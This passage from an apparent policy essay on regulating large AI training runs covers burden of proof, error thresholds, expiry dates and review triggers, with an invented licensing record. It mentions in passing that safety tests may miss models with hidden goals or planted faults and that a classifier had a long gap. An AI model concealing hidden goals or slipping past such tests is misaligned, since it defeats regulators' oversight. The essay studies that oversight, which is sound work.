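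Even ordinary business can raise the cost of stopping. If new contracts increased *H* from 1 to 3 while *K* stayed at 9, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 per cent, so a developer could raise how much proof its critics need by spending money. A judge should therefore count only what a halt would waste, such as data centres standing idle, and leave out money that is gone either way. Investors who knew that a halt was under discussion also have a weak claim to protection, as Revesz and Lienke argued about the owners of power stations.

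The dropped commitments had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, because its failure to give assurance counted as a reason to slow down. Without them, someone else has to show that the company should stop. A company can later remove a burden it assigns itself, which is a reason to put important ones in law or in a contract with an outside body. Developers can still change course, though. Cotra notes that after a wave of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety.

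### Expiry dates and review triggers

Whether a rule expires determines who bears the burden of proof later. If legislators are deadlocked, a one-year halt lapses, but a halt with no end date stays in force. A one-year training licence has the opposite effect, because the developer has to stop when it lapses unless somebody renews it. The rule's drafters should say openly which side will have to win the next vote.

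An expiry date does not guarantee that a rule will be reconsidered. In 2008 Congress gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, an expiry date, and it renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Legislators may have had good reasons each time, but a rule with an expiry date can still last for decades. It helps to require new evidence for each renewal and to limit how long each one lasts.

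Scheduled reviews alone are too slow for AI, so a decision should also list events that reopen it early. One is the arrival of a clearly more capable model, since the METR review judged the risk low mainly because the models had limited abilities. Another is the failure of a safeguard. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, and lowered an earlier safety rating as a result. A third is the failure of a test that the decision relied on. The company also found that its best tests of AI research ability had become too easy to distinguish stronger models.

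People can disagree about whether a triggering event has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer has an interest in deciding that its models have not crossed a threshold, so the trigger should name a measurement and give somebody outside the company the authority to read it. There should also be triggers for ending a halt, such as an outside evaluator showing that a test reliably catches models with deliberately planted faults.

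### A model record

The record below is for an imaginary regulator that can license large training runs. Developer A wants to train a model using four times the computing power it used for its largest existing one. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Record of decision, 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Options | Grant the licence; grant it in stages, with tests after each; defer for six months; refuse with no end date |
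| Baseline | What would happen without the licence: A keeps selling its present models, and two foreign competitors keep training |
| Reason for baseline | We want to know what the licence itself would change |
| Result against it | Granting brings better products six months sooner and adds a risk of catastrophe; deferring adds neither |
| Rival baseline | The present trend, in which A trains the model now |
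| Result against the rival | Deferring loses six months of benefits and removes the added risk. The ranking of the options is the same |
| Costs of error | Needless deferral: 1. Wrongly granting: between 30 and 120, allowing for the danger from competitors that deferral would not prevent |
| Threshold | Between 0.8 and 3.2 per cent |
| Estimated risk | Between 0.5 and 4 per cent. The evaluators had access to A's test results but doubt that the tests would detect hidden goals |
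| Burden | On A, because the estimate does not settle the matter, A controls the evidence, and a six-month deferral is easy to reverse |
| Standard | An outside evaluator must find it more likely than not that the risk is below 0.8 per cent |
| Decision | Defer for six months. A has not met the standard |
| Best argument against | Training in stages might narrow the estimate sooner. We rejected it because nobody has shown that the tests work on a partly trained model |
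| Review date | 1 September 2027. The deferral lapses on that day unless we renew it on new evidence, and we may renew it once |
| Earlier review | If a competitor releases a comparable model, if an evaluator validates a better test, or if one of A's present models causes a serious incident |

The lapse on 1 September would give A its licence by default, so the regulator has the burden of proof from that date. A more cautious regulator could write the opposite rule, but it would have to justify letting a six-month deferral become permanent without a decision.

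### Common faults and how they show

- Mixed baselines: the record counts the harms of one option from today's conditions and the harms of another from the expected trend. Look for a different comparison in each row.
- An assumed burden: the decision rests on a phrase such as "there is no evidence of danger" or "nobody has shown that it is safe", with no reason why that side should lose.
- Weak tests taken as proof: the record reports that a model passed but not how often a dangerous model would pass.
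- A vague verdict: the risk is "low", with no figure. A 2 per cent risk is below a threshold of 10 per cent and above one of 1 per cent.
- A missing cost: *H* or *K* is zero, infinite or absent. The threshold then comes out at zero or 100 per cent, or the record has none.
- A moving standard: the amount of proof required changes after the evidence arrives. Compare the dated drafts.
- An old verdict on a new system: the evidence concerns a less capable model than the one in the application.
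- An empty review: the date passes without a decision, or the renewal repeats the previous reasons word for word.
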